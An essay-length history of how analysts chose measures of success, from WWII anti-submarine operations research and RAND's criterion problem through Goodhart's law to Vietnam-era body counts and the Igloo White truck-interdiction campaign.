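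Even if a net was a bad purchase, the captain of a ship that already carried one had to decide whether to use it. Nets slowed a ship by about 17%. Sternhell and Thorndike calculated that this would make a 14-knot ship sailing alone about 3.5 times as vulnerable, which more than cancelled the net's protection. A 10-knot ship was already slow enough for a U-boat to catch, so it lost little by slowing down and was safer with the net.

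The US Navy's electric torpedo, the Mark 18, also did what its designers intended. Unlike the older steam torpedoes, it left no visible wake, and the Navy expected this to protect its submarines from counterattack. But it was slower, running at 29 knots compared with the steam torpedo's 46. The analysts compared four months of attacks and found that steam torpedoes succeeded 1.14 times as often against merchant ships. Merchant convoy escorts counterattacked no less often or accurately when the torpedo left no wake. Morse and Kimball report an estimate that, if all US submarines had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships, and the change would probably not have saved any US submarines. The Mark 18 did better against large warships, so the analysts recommended keeping it for those.

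A low score could also mislead. The magnetic airborne detector could find a submerged submarine from an aircraft, but only within about 100 yards. It searched the sea 50 to 100 times more slowly than radar, and crews had spent thousands of fruitless hours with it over the North Atlantic. But the Strait of Gibraltar was narrow enough for the detector to cover, and U-boats were passing through submerged, where radar could not detect them. Aircraft with the detector set up a barrier there and made two contacts that led to sinkings in the first two months, and a third soon afterwards. The U-boats then stopped trying to enter the Mediterranean for more than six months.

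### What a search rate could reveal

A commander who looked only at ships saved would have known little about why the figure changed. For that the analysts needed measures of how well crews and equipment did their particular tasks. The most useful was the operational sweep rate, the area of sea that one aircraft effectively searched in an hour. Morse and Kimball defined it as

Q = (C × A) / (N × T)

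where C is the number of contacts with the enemy, A the area searched, N the estimated number of enemy craft in it, and T the total hours of searching. Dividing by N and T allows for months with more U-boats or more flying. The analysts could then compare Q with a theoretical rate, which is twice the range of detection multiplied by the aircraft's speed. For a patrol aircraft flying at 150 knots that could see a surfaced U-boat 10 miles away, this is 2 × 10 × 150, or 3,000 square miles an hour.

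In the first half of 1942, British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay achieved a rate of about 300. Morse and Kimball attributed most of the gap to U-boats staying submerged by day, when most of the aircraft flew, and some of it to tired lookouts. That summer a few aircraft with radar and searchlights began attacking U-boats on the surface at night, and the rate rose. By late summer it was falling abruptly, to about a fifth of its earlier level.

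*Offensive Search*, a further chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, shows the same change in monthly averages.

| Period | Flying hours | U-boat crossings | Sightings | Crossings sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942 | 3,400 | 71 | 30 | 43% |
| October 1942–January 1943 | 3,800 | 117 | 15 | 13% |
| February–July 1943 | 5,500 | 101 | 61 | 60% |

Sightings halved in the second period, even though more U-boats crossed the Bay and aircraft flew slightly more. The Germans had begun to fit their U-boats with receivers that picked up British radar and gave crews time to dive. Early in 1943 the British started to install radar on a shorter wavelength that these receivers could not detect, and the share of crossings sighted rose again.

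This is a strong case for keeping measures of performance. Merchant sinkings would have been a poor guide to the problem, because they also depended on convoy routes, escorts, the weather and the number of U-boats at sea. The sweep rate showed that the problem was in the search itself. It is less clear how much earlier the sweep rate gave warning than shipping losses would have. Morse and Kimball say only that the rate stayed low for several months before it was obvious that the British needed a new measure.

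Analysts also could not identify the cause from the rate alone. The low results continued into the winter, when flying was harder, so the season may explain some of them. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, in the same report, suggests that the receivers may have worked partly by restoring U-boat crews' confidence. On this account, the night attacks had frightened crews into surfacing by day, and the receivers encouraged them to return to surfacing at night, which was safer. McCue (1990) reanalysed the campaign in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* and found that seasonal effects did not fully explain the changes in the rate.

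The analysts could narrow down the cause by comparing aircraft that used radar with aircraft that did not. In 1941 Coastal Command suspected that U-boats were detecting its radar, so aircraft off Brest switched it off on alternate weeks. They made 3 contacts in 528 hours without radar and 8 in 541 hours with it, which did not support the suspicion. Intelligence later confirmed that U-boats did not yet have radar receivers at the time. Near Trinidad in late 1942, the search rate fell just as far for aircraft without radar as for those with it, so receivers could hardly explain the drop.

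Such comparisons also helped prevent overreaction. In late 1943 the Germans introduced a receiver for the new wavelength, and contacts began to vanish from radar screens before the aircraft arrived. Several squadrons switched off their radar. Analysts calculated that night patrols over the Bay should have produced 149 contacts between October 1943 and January 1944, but crews sighted only 46 U-boats. Even if the receivers caused the whole shortfall, they had cut sightings by 69%. Radar normally covered several times as much sea as a lookout, so crews were still better off using it.

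A performance measure can mislead when it is only a raw count. In one region that Morse and Kimball describe, aircraft made many more contacts near the shore than far out, but three-quarters of the flying was near the shore, and an hour in the outer zone was about ten times as productive. The raw count alone would have suggested flying even more near the shore. When planners moved some patrols outward, the U-boats there became more cautious and the advantage fell to about three times. There were still other reasons to fly inshore, since finding U-boats was not the patrols' only purpose.

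### The analysts' method

The procedure in Morse and Kimball begins with records of past operations. An analyst looks at how the results varied with things people could change, such as the number of escorts or the altitude of a patrol. The analyst then tries several measures to find one that responds to those changes and reflects what the commander wants. The count of aircraft shot down did not reflect what the commander wanted. Choosing the measure was often most of the work, and the calculation afterwards needed only simple arithmetic.

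Rough numbers were good enough at first because many operations fell so far short of what was possible that removing one fault could improve the result several times over. Morse and Kimball worked to the nearest factor of about three. If a result was within that factor of the theoretical best, they looked for improvements elsewhere.

The analysts' work on depth charges shows the whole process. British aircraft had set the charges to explode 50 feet down, a compromise between squadrons that wanted deep settings and those that wanted shallow ones. The analysts found that in half of all attacks the U-boat was still at least partly visible when the charge fell. Fifty feet was too deep for those attacks, which were also the most accurate. If the U-boat had already dived, the aircrew could only guess where it was, so there was little point in choosing a setting to suit that case. The analysts calculated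 that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the chance of success. Commanders adopted it and told pilots not to attack a U-boat that had been under for more than half a minute. Within a few months, attacks were more than twice as effective.

Morse and Kimball wanted the analyst to work directly with the officer who had authority over the operation. The officer knew which questions needed an answer and could order a trial of the result. If two reasonable measures favoured different actions, they thought the report should set out both measures and let the officer choose between them. Their example was a traffic system, where the aim could be fewer accidents, a greater flow of cars or some ratio of the two. They also thought a report should usually contain conclusions but no recommendations, although the studies of nets and torpedoes both made them.

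McCue judged that analysts in 1990 rarely chose measures as successfully as the wartime analysts had. Much of their work concerned proposed weapons, and unlike the analysts who studied the merchant ships' guns, they had no record of real attacks to check a measure against.

### Limits the analysts stated

The method required many similar operations. Aircraft patrols and convoy crossings suited it, but major naval and land battles were few and complicated, and Morse and Kimball thought that large-scale strategy would always be an art. The records also covered only what commanders had already tried. Once a tactic worked, most units adopted it, so the data could show the effect of a small adjustment but not of a completely different approach. The analysts needed theory, deliberate experiments or long talks with the crews to assess such an approach. They did not substitute the crews' opinions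 for records, because people tend to remember exciting events and forget the rest.

Morse and Kimball listed politics, morale and tradition as considerations that could not be put into numbers, and left it to the commander to weigh them against the calculation. Guns on merchant ships, for example, made the crews feel safer regardless of their effect on attacking bombers. For bombing and area gunfire, they advised analysts to count only physical damage and to say plainly that the figure left out the effect on morale. The choice of unit could also decide a comparison in advance. If analysts compared raids on cities with attacks on shipping by the money value of the destruction, they would count houses that might matter little to the enemy's war effort. Morse and Kimball preferred to measure the labour needed to replace what had been destroyed, but doubted that anyone below a high level of command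 could get the data.

They let these considerations decide between options whose results differed by a factor of two or less, but not outweigh a factor of ten. That seems a sensible rule for aircraft patrols, where both options serve the same goal. It is less convincing when the unmeasured consideration is the goal itself, or a rule against certain ways of achieving it.

Even a well-chosen figure went out of date. Morse and Kimball warned that their ranking of aircraft missions changed as the war went on. Sternhell and Thorndike thought the only lasting conclusion from the whole campaign was that each side kept countering the other's new weapons and tactics, so no other finding stayed true for long.

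## Why a better score can leave the mission unmet

After the war, analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, compared bombers and bases for a nuclear war. They could calculate which option did best by a given test. But unlike the convoy analysts, they had no records to show whether the test was a good one, because nobody had fought such a war. RAND's economists came to see choosing the test as the central difficulty of the work, and called it the criterion problem.

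### A test that stands in for the aim

In the spring of 1953 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, published the argument in an operations research journal, and McKean (1953) elaborated it in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*. The argument starts from the premise that nobody can calculate the true aim directly. Ideally, a firm would project its total profit under each option, a government would project its citizens' welfare, and each would pick the option with the highest total. But even profit is not a single number. One policy may earn more this year and less in five years, and another may earn more on average but risk huge losses. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much delay and risk matter, which can't be worked out from the accounts.

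An analyst therefore ranks the options by a criterion, a rule or test that stands in for the aim. McKean's running example is a firm that makes industrial machinery and must choose how to deliver parts to its customers. Its researchers might look for the largest expected profit, the most revenue for a given cost, the most deliveries for a given cost, or the lowest cost of reaching every customer within 48 hours. Expected profit is the closest of these to what the owners want but also the hardest to project, so the researchers will probably settle for a simpler criterion.

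McKean illustrated the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding car. The policeman was gaining on the car when its driver, who had secretly had the engine souped up, accelerated out of sight. The policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his speed by the gap between the two vehicles, a method that had worked until the other driver did something new.

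McKean also borrowed the common illustration of a footballer who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. The player's speed and footwork would score highly on any measure of performance, but every stride makes the result worse for his team. Spectators see the mistake at once, but a large organisation can make the same one without anyone noticing, because it divides its decisions among many people.

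### Decisions divided among levels

The argument also assumes that decisions are divided among levels. A firm's top managers cannot compare every possible use of every dollar, so they set broad budgets and leave narrower choices to departments, which leave still narrower ones to foremen. McKean used the term sub-optimisation for cases where managers below the top level pick the best option from a limited list. Each level needs its own criterion, because a foreman cannot work out how a change on the shop floor will affect the firm's profits.

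One level of an organisation can therefore do better by its own test while the whole organisation does worse. Profits can fall when a sales department maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, a production department minimises the cost of each unit, or a foreman minimises rejects. The foreman, for instance, could cut rejects by slowing the line so much that the firm misses its orders. McKean expected the problem to be worse in government, which has no equivalent of profit to expose the mistake. A government office might judge itself by licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist.

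The trouble often comes from costs and gains that fall on someone else. Suppose the machinery firm already owns some idle trucks. The delivery department may treat them as free, although another department could use them or the firm could sell them. If the department sends some parts by truck, the firm's other goods may no longer fill a railway carload, and another department will pay the higher freight rate. The delivery department may also ignore gains, such as advertising painted on the sides of the trucks. McKean compared these effects to those of a factory that burns soft coal and raises its neighbours' laundry bills.

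Ratios cause particular trouble because they hide the scale of what an option achieves. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a history of the criterion problem by a former Pentagon analyst, quotes McKean's 1964 example of two bombing systems. One would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion and the other 200 targets for $50 billion. The small system destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the large one only 4, but a country that bought the small system might save money and lose the war. RAND had used similar criteria in its first large bombing study, which ranked aircraft by the damage they did for a fixed cost and per pound of aircraft lost, and recommended turboprop bombers over jets. The Air Force rejected the advice. According to Watts, the study arguably neglected what the Air Force would lose by not adopting jet propulsion.

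The argument shows only that a better score *can* leave the whole worse off. McKean did not estimate how often this happens, and he thought some partial analyses were much better than others. But he said nobody can show that improving a partial score generally brings an organisation closer to its aim, and that some partial analyses may do worse than flipping a coin.

### The delivery firm in numbers

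Invented figures for the delivery firm show how this can happen without an arithmetical mistake. Suppose the delivery department has 100 driver-days to allocate each month. A driver can make 2 deliveries a day on near runs, each worth 1 unit of profit, or 1 delivery a day on far runs, worth 5 units.

| Allocation | Driver-days near | Driver-days far | Deliveries | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 150 | 350 |
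| All near | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| All far | 0 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Even split with 20 more driver-days | 60 | 60 | 180 | 420 |

If the firm judges the department by its deliveries, the manager should send every driver on near runs. Deliveries then rise by a third, from 150 to 200, and value falls by 43%, from 350 to 200. Each driver-day that the manager moves from far to near runs adds one delivery and loses 3 units of value, so the allocation that is best for the firm produces the fewest deliveries.

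The firm could have had good evidence for choosing deliveries as its criterion. Suppose the department had always split its drivers evenly between near and far runs, and only the number of driver-days changed from month to month. With 20 more driver-days, deliveries and value would both rise by 20%. In every month on record, value would equal deliveries multiplied by 2.33, a perfect correlation. An analyst who relied on that correlation would predict a value of 467 for 200 deliveries, but if the manager reached 200 by sending every driver on near runs, the value would be only 200.

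The records were accurate, but they covered only changes in the number of drivers, not changes in the split. Once the firm starts to reward deliveries, the manager looks for any way to raise them, including ways nobody had tried when the correlation was recorded. Morse and Kimball had noticed the same limit in wartime records, which covered only what commanders had already done. So whether a proxy is good depends partly on what the person using it can change. If the manager could change the number of driver-days but not the split, deliveries would be a sound target.

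### Goodhart's law

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He was writing about British monetary policy, which had relied on past relationships between the money supply, interest rates and incomes. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The pressure on a measure can come from a bonus scheme, an ambitious manager or a learning algorithm.

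David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under the law, namely causal, regressional, extremal and adversarial. The delivery firm's failure was causal. Deliveries and value had risen together because extra driver-days increased both, so increasing deliveries in another way did not increase value.

The regressional kind arises because every measure contains some noise. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between drivers' monthly totals. If the firm picks a driver who made 20 more deliveries than average, it should expect that driver to be only about 10 above average next month, because drivers with the highest totals have usually been lucky as well as skilful. This is the mildest of the four failures, because the firm has still probably chosen a good driver, even if the next total is disappointing.

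In the extremal kind, the relationship between the score and the mission holds over the ordinary range but not outside it. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, gave an example from anti-submarine warfare, although he did not use this vocabulary. Warships form a screen around a convoy, and an analyst might rate a formation by its probability of stopping submarines from getting through. A navy could get a perfect score by keeping all its ships in harbour. If the analyst rules that out, the best answer is probably an extremely dense screen, which leaves enough warships for only a few convoys, so too little cargo may cross the ocean. Among the screens that navies used, a lower chance of penetration may well have gone with more cargo delivered. Hitch advised analysts to distrust any criterion that needs repeated constraints to prevent absurd results.

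The adversarial kind requires a second party who knows the measure and has their own aims. If the firm paid its drivers per delivery, they could split one order into two drops. People usually mean this failure when they talk about gaming a target, but the other three can happen even when everyone is honest and wants the organisation to succeed.

Even in the adversarial case, people need not lie or be lazy. *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (Quade, 1981), a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, repeats an example about traffic police from the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Officers who want to punish as many speeders as possible should hide and ambush them. Officers who want fewer accidents should probably patrol where drivers can see them, though they will catch fewer people. If the city rewards arrests, officers may work just as hard at something less useful.

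### When the force works to the metric

*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) presents a formal model of war that also concerns how soldiers direct their effort rather than how much effort they make. It is a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do something, and the agent knows more about the situation and may have different aims. The principal is the political and military leadership in the capital, and the agent is the armed force in the field. Most such models assume that the agent would rather not work. Blanken and Lepore instead assume that soldiers use all the resources they are given, and ask only how they divide them among actions such as air strikes and development projects.

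The leadership's gain depends on the force's action and on the state of the world, such as the enemy's strength. The force sees that state before it acts. The leadership cannot see the state, the action or the gain, only a metric, which is a number that also depends on the state and the action. Blanken and Lepore use "metric" for both measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. The war ends only when the leadership is certain that the gain has reached the level it set as its goal.

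They illustrate this with a force that can attack directly or indirectly and an enemy that is either weak or strong. The goal is a value of at least 10, which the leadership can reach only by directly attacking a weak enemy. The table gives the true value of each combination and its score on three possible metrics.

| What happens | True value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
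| Direct attack on a weak enemy | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Indirect attack on a weak enemy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct attack on a strong enemy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect attack on a strong enemy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the force tries to get the highest score. Under metric 1, it always chooses the right attack, direct against a weak enemy and indirect against a strong one. But the score is 1 either way, so the leadership cannot tell a value of 20 from a value of 5 and keeps fighting a war it may already have won.

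Under metric 2, the force attacks a weak enemy indirectly, for a score of 1, and a strong enemy directly, for a score of 2. The leadership can work out exactly what happened from the score, but the force makes the worse choice in both cases and never achieves the goal of the war.

Metric 3 is a compromise. If the enemy is weak, the force attacks directly, the score is 2, and the leadership knows that it has won. If the enemy is strong, either attack scores 1, so the leadership learns that the enemy is strong but not which attack the force chose.

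The example separates two properties that people tend to merge when they ask for "better metrics". A metric is informative if different situations produce different scores. It gives good incentives if the force raises its score by doing what the leadership wants. Blanken and Lepore think the debate about the war in Afghanistan dealt only with how informative the metrics were.

The two properties need not conflict. If a direct attack on a strong enemy scored 0 on metric 3 instead of 1, the force would choose correctly in both cases and the leadership could tell the cases apart. The model assumes that no metric is perfect and that each improvement in information or incentives requires giving something up. These assumptions seem realistic for a war in which the leadership cannot observe what it most wants to know, but how much the two properties conflict will depend on which metrics are available.

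In the general version, the leadership chooses how much information (x) and how much incentive value (y) its metric will have. It does not know whether the force will pursue the leadership's aim whatever the metric or will pursue the metric itself. It gives the first possibility a probability μ. Its expected payoff is

U = μ[V₀ − Φ₀(x)] + (1 − μ)[V₁(y) − Φ₁(x, y)] − C(x + y)

V₀ is the immediate gain when the force pursues the aim, and V₁ is the immediate gain when it pursues the metric. Φ₀ and Φ₁ are the future costs of continued war in those two cases, and C is the cost of the metric. Apart from its effect on C, y matters only when the force pursues the metric. A leadership that is sure its force pursues the aim (μ = 1) should therefore spend everything on information.

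Blanken and Lepore place the United States in the Second World War in this category. Their reason comes from the management scholar Steven Kerr, who pointed out in 1975 that American conscripts served until the war was over, so they could get home by winning it. They contrast this with Vietnam, where soldiers went home after a year whether or not the war was being won.

If the force is pursuing the metric but the leadership thinks it might be pursuing the aim, the leadership will put more into information and less into incentives than it would if it knew the truth. It will also be too optimistic. Suppose a certain score would mean a true value of 12 if the force pursues the aim and 4 if it pursues the metric. A leadership that thinks the force is 75% likely to be pursuing the aim will expect a value of 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, when the true value is 4.

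The proof of this second result assumes that the metric's incentives are imperfect, that either kind of force can produce any given score, and that circumstances that raise the score also raise the true value. It also assumes that the leadership does not change its opinion of the force when it sees the score. In a long war, leaders ought to learn something from years of good scores without a victory, so the model fits best where they are slow to doubt their own forces.

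The same arithmetic can also make leaders too pessimistic. If the force was pursuing the aim all along, a leadership that had doubts about this would expect 10 when the true value was 12. Leaders with well-calibrated doubts would not be too optimistic on average. The result describes the effect of misplaced trust and does not show that metrics make leaders optimistic in general.

Blanken and Lepore conclude that a poor metric can prolong a war. In their model, this happens because the force does the wrong things or because the leadership cannot recognise that it has reached its goal. They assume, rather than derive, that better information and incentives reduce the future cost of the conflict. The model does not include optimism directly in that cost, but optimism could raise it, because leaders who think they are close to success have little reason to change the plan or the metric.

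### Replies to the argument

No organisation can avoid sub-optimisation, and McKean did not suggest that any should try. Even a person with a household budget decides how much to spend on clothes and later chooses shoes without comparing them to every other possible purchase. The practical question is whether a lower level's criterion is consistent with the aims above it. Hitch thought in 1956 that analysts could often choose a consistent criterion, because they can recognise the general features of the larger problem without solving it in detail. For the submarine screen, they need only remember that the navy wants cargo to cross the ocean.

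A local criterion can fit the larger aim for some items but not for others. McKean noted that soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it, which is what the Defense Department wants. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance, they might economise in ways the department would not like.

Some proxies also seem to work well. Quade says that a proxy is good if achieving it closely reflects achieving the real objective, and offers the travel time of fire engines as an example. The fire department in Wilmington wanted to reduce deaths, injuries and damage, but fire services knew too little about how these depended on where they placed their engines. So the department and its analysts used the travel time to individual locations, the average travel time across a region and the workload of each fire company.

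A shorter travel time helps directly, because a crew can't put out a fire until its engine arrives, whereas the number of deliveries rose with value only because of a third factor. Wilmington also aimed to keep each of its three measures at an acceptable level rather than maximize any one of them. A department that cared only about travel time might station every engine in the densest district or tell its crews to drive recklessly. Quade's judgement that travel time serves well as a proxy is plausible, but he gives no figures for lives or property saved.

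He is much less satisfied with other common proxies. Some people judge schools by spending per pupil, which is an input and doesn't measure what pupils learn. Others judge refuse collection by tons collected per man-hour, which doesn't measure whether the streets are clean. Rat bites, fires in uncollected rubbish and valid complaints from residents would be better measures, although each covers only one aspect of the service.

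Another reply is to question whether there is a fixed aim that the criterion fails to match. Hitch argued in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960) that means and ends differ only by level, and that analysts must help clarify objectives rather than hope for some authority to supply them. Quade reports from long experience that decision-makers seldom have carefully worked-out objectives. An official may ask where to put a new medical centre when the real purpose is to improve health in the district, which several neighbourhood clinics might do better. The official may see this only after the analyst has worked out what each option would lead to. Finding a mismatch between the score and the aim can therefore be useful, provided somebody is still free to change the score.

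RAND's best-known example is a study of bomber bases that Wohlstetter began in 1951. The Air Force had asked where it should build bases overseas, and Congress had set aside $1.5 billion for them that year. The question seemed to be about terrain, climate and construction costs, and Wohlstetter nearly turned the work down as too tedious. But he realised that bases near the Soviet Union would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces improved. His team compared four arrangements:

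1. Bombers fly from advanced overseas bases in wartime.
2. Bombers fly from overseas bases further back.
3. Bombers fly from the United States and refuel in the air.
4. Bombers fly from the United States and refuel on the ground at overseas staging bases.

According to Watts, the team eventually judged these options mainly by whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to strike back. By that test, both kinds of overseas operating base were too exposed. Refuelling in the air kept the bombers safer but cost too much, because extending the B-47's radius from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles this way would have multiplied the cost of the system by ten. The team recommended American bases with ground refuelling overseas, and the Air Force adopted the plan. Quade later credited the study with saving $1 billion in construction costs and making the bombers more secure.

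If the study had kept to the original question, it could have found the cheapest sites for bases that would not have survived the first day of a war. The team gave the Air Force about 92 briefings, which helped because the Air Force could follow the change of question as it happened. Nobody tested the plan in a real attack, so its reputation rests on the reasoning, the savings and the Air Force's approval.

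Analysts who revise the aim during the analysis risk moving it towards whatever they can measure. Wohlstetter's team moved towards something harder to estimate than construction costs, which is some reassurance that they avoided this. Quade advises analysts to ask critical outsiders with no stake in the result what is really at issue. He also objects to combining several objectives into one weighted score, because the weights then express the analyst's values and not those of the people responsible for the decision.

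### Whether there is a general method

In 1956 Hitch complained that operations researchers had no theory for choosing criteria and showed little interest in developing one. Many took the first criterion that came to mind. Others let the client choose, or ran every criterion they could think of through a computer and chose the option that most of the results favored. He suspected that they avoided the subject because it involved value judgements and so did not seem scientific. He thought researchers would eventually develop a theory, probably after some bad ones.

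Six decades later, Watts concluded that no general method for choosing criteria is known, and that the choice will still depend substantially on subjective judgement. He based this on a comparison of cases as different as the Atlantic convoys, the bombing of Germany, the rise of the West after 1500 and the use of gross domestic product to compare economies. In each case the right criterion depended on particulars such as the goals, the available data and the time allowed for a decision. He acknowledged that he did not select the cases at random and that it may be impossible to prove that no general solution exists.

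His cases make it very unlikely that one criterion could suit every problem. They are weaker evidence against a general *method*, because one method could recommend different criteria depending on the facts, just as a doctor can use one diagnostic procedure and prescribe different drugs. The conclusion that nobody has found such a method is better supported than the suggestion that nobody could find one.

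Some criteria are still better than others, even without a method for choosing among them. Hitch thought that analysts could not identify the best criterion but could often tell a good one from a very bad one. An analyst needs no theory to reject a measure of convoy protection on which a navy can score well by staying in port.

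## Whether effectiveness can be measured in war: Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

Analysts of the Atlantic convoys could count the cargo arriving in port, which was the outcome they wanted. In Vietnam, US forces fought guerrillas and regular troops in a war with no front line, and their leaders never settled on a definition of victory. The US put more effort into measuring progress than anyone had in any earlier war. Whether the measures captured effectiveness is still disputed, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan reopened the argument.

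### Bodies and hamlets

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, had analysed bomber operations in the Second World War and later run the Ford Motor Company. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of military assessment from the research organisation CNA, describes how he brought the same quantitative methods to the Vietnam War. In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, and until 1968 its main measure of progress was the number of enemy dead. Staffs looked for a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them.

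The body count could not show by itself whether the war had passed the crossover point, which depended on enemy replacements as well as deaths. It looked like a measure of effectiveness because it described a change in the enemy, but small errors in the count could reverse the answer. If the enemy recruited 900 soldiers a month and US units reported killing 1,000, the war would seem to have passed the crossover point. But if a third of the reported dead were civilians or invented, the enemy would be growing by more than 200 a month. Mushen and Schroden report that units inflated their counts to please headquarters, that some included civilians, and that many could not confirm the deaths they claimed.

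Commanders counted enemy dead to measure progress before McNamara. Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine intelligence officer, traces the practice to Korea in a chapter of Williams, Bexfield and colleagues' *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume. While General MacArthur's army was advancing up the peninsula, it could measure progress by the ground it took. After the front stalled in 1951, commanders counted enemy dead instead, although the stated aim was to bring the enemy to negotiate.

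Connable also describes the report for September 1967 that General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, sent to Washington. It recorded that aircraft had moved 33,970 South Vietnamese troops around one region, that a stretch of provincial road had improved from amber to green, and that one operation had killed 70 Viet Cong, the guerrillas in the South. Other reports listed the bars of soap that troops had given to villagers. Connable objects that 70 deaths meant little without a reliable total of Viet Cong or some evidence that such losses were pushing them towards defeat.

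The Hamlet Evaluation System came closer to the war's political purpose because it tried to measure conditions where people lived. Each month it gathered survey data on 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets, the settlements that made up a village. Analysts scored each hamlet on six factors and combined the scores into one "overall pacification number" for senior officials. According to Mushen and Schroden, the scores could be highly arbitrary, and combining them removed the local detail that explained them. American advisers in the provinces also wrote long, well-informed accounts of their districts, but in 1969 the command limited each one to four pages.

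### A computer on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South partly by truck along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and tracks through the jungle of southern Laos. McNamara decided in 1966 that bombing North Vietnam had failed, and he backed a group of scientists' plan for an electronic barrier instead. The part of the barrier in Laos became known as Igloo White. Correll writes in *Igloo White* that aircraft dropped 20,000 sensors along the Trail.

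The fullest account is by Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history. On a typical night the system worked like this:

1. Sensors along a road picked up the noise or vibration of passing trucks and transmitted a signal.
2. Aircraft overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.
3. An IBM computer processed the signals, and analysts used their order and timing to estimate where a convoy was heading and how fast.
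4. The centre radioed target information to gunships and bombers.
5. The crews attacked and reported how many trucks they had destroyed or damaged.

People still made the decisions, but a machine selected much of what they looked at. A former commander of the unit that ran the centre watched it work during the dry season of 1970–71. He concluded that it was locating and tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes, and thought nobody would do better within ten years except by direct observation. This part of the system was very good when judged by a measure of performance.

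The Air Force judged the campaign largely by the reports in the last step. For 1970–71 the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war in the region, claimed 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged. It later tightened its criteria and removed about 1,500 from that count. Its claims for four dry seasons totaled 46,000 trucks.

Other figures make these totals hard to believe. The surveillance centre's own analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time, so the claims for a single season were about six times the fleet. Repaired trucks that were hit again and newly imported ones might explain some of the excess, but North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force until 1968 and believed in the campaign, said that claims had at times been double the enemy's whole inventory.

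The Air Force tried to check these claims. Crews of AC-130 gunships, which accounted for 12,741 of the season's claims, tried to videotape their attacks, but fires and explosions often blinded the cameras, and interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. Even a confirmed hit did not always mean a destroyed truck. The commander of one special operations wing insisted that his crews claimed a truck only if it blew up or burned, but an officer in the air control centre called the totals impossible to prove.

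Besides the problem of fake or mistaken claims, the system could count its successes but not most of its failures, because the Air Force planted sensors only along the roads it knew about. When a convoy took an unknown road, there was no signal, no attack and no entry in the records. Longer strings of sensors helped analysts notice when trucks turned off a known road, but not when they had never been on one.

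In 1972 the centre took on other targets, with worse results. It modified some sensors to listen for the generators of anti-aircraft missile batteries. A visiting officer described how a sensor once picked up a generator and aircraft bombed the spot within minutes, destroying the sensor. The centre then used more than 700 sensors, at a cost of about $5.2 million, to search for North Vietnamese artillery. Their reports contributed to 204 air strikes and to claims that seven guns had been destroyed or damaged, but the centre could not prove any of these claims.

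### How much got through

The bombing was meant to reduce the supplies reaching the South, and estimates of that differed far more than estimates of trucks.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force, soon after the season | 1970–71 | 11.7% of the cargo entering Laos got through |
| General Momyer, some years later | 1970–71 | About a quarter got through |
| Thomas Thayer, who led a Pentagon office analysing the war | Campaign as a whole | More than two-thirds of what started down the Trail reached the battlefield |
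| General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force intelligence chief | 1968–69 | Air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15% of the enemy's logistics |

The rows measure slightly different things, and Keegan was describing earlier seasons. But for the same 60,158 tons entering Laos, the Seventh Air Force's figure leaves the enemy about 7,000 tons, while Momyer's leaves about 15,000, roughly twice as much. Keegan's view is notable because he ran the intelligence staff of the command that was making the truck claims. He said that interdiction, the attempt to cut off supplies on their way to the front, had worked about as well as he and his colleagues expected, and that their expectations had been low.

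Thayer's estimate that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the Trail matters more than any of these figures. If two-thirds of that arrived, about a thirtieth of the country's imports supplied the war in the South. If the bombers had destroyed two-thirds of the cargo instead of one-third, North Vietnam could have delivered the same amount by sending a tenth of its imports, provided it had the trucks and roads to carry them. Thayer thought the bombing probably did limit the fighting, but only at a high level.

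Supplies reached communist forces through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville as well as along the Trail, until a coup closed the port to them in 1970. Destroying a truck in Laos would have mattered less while a ship could deliver the same cargo further south. The US command in Vietnam and the Central Intelligence Agency disagreed about the Sihanoukville route, and an article published by the CIA attributes this to differences in how they used evidence.

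On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. The commander of the Pacific Air Forces asked his analysts how they had missed so much equipment. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, answered that the sensors had covered only the known roads that motor vehicles could use, and that much of the material had probably come by other routes. The network may have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails. By then the United States had spent about $2 billion setting up the sensor barrier, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and roughly $200 million a year running it.

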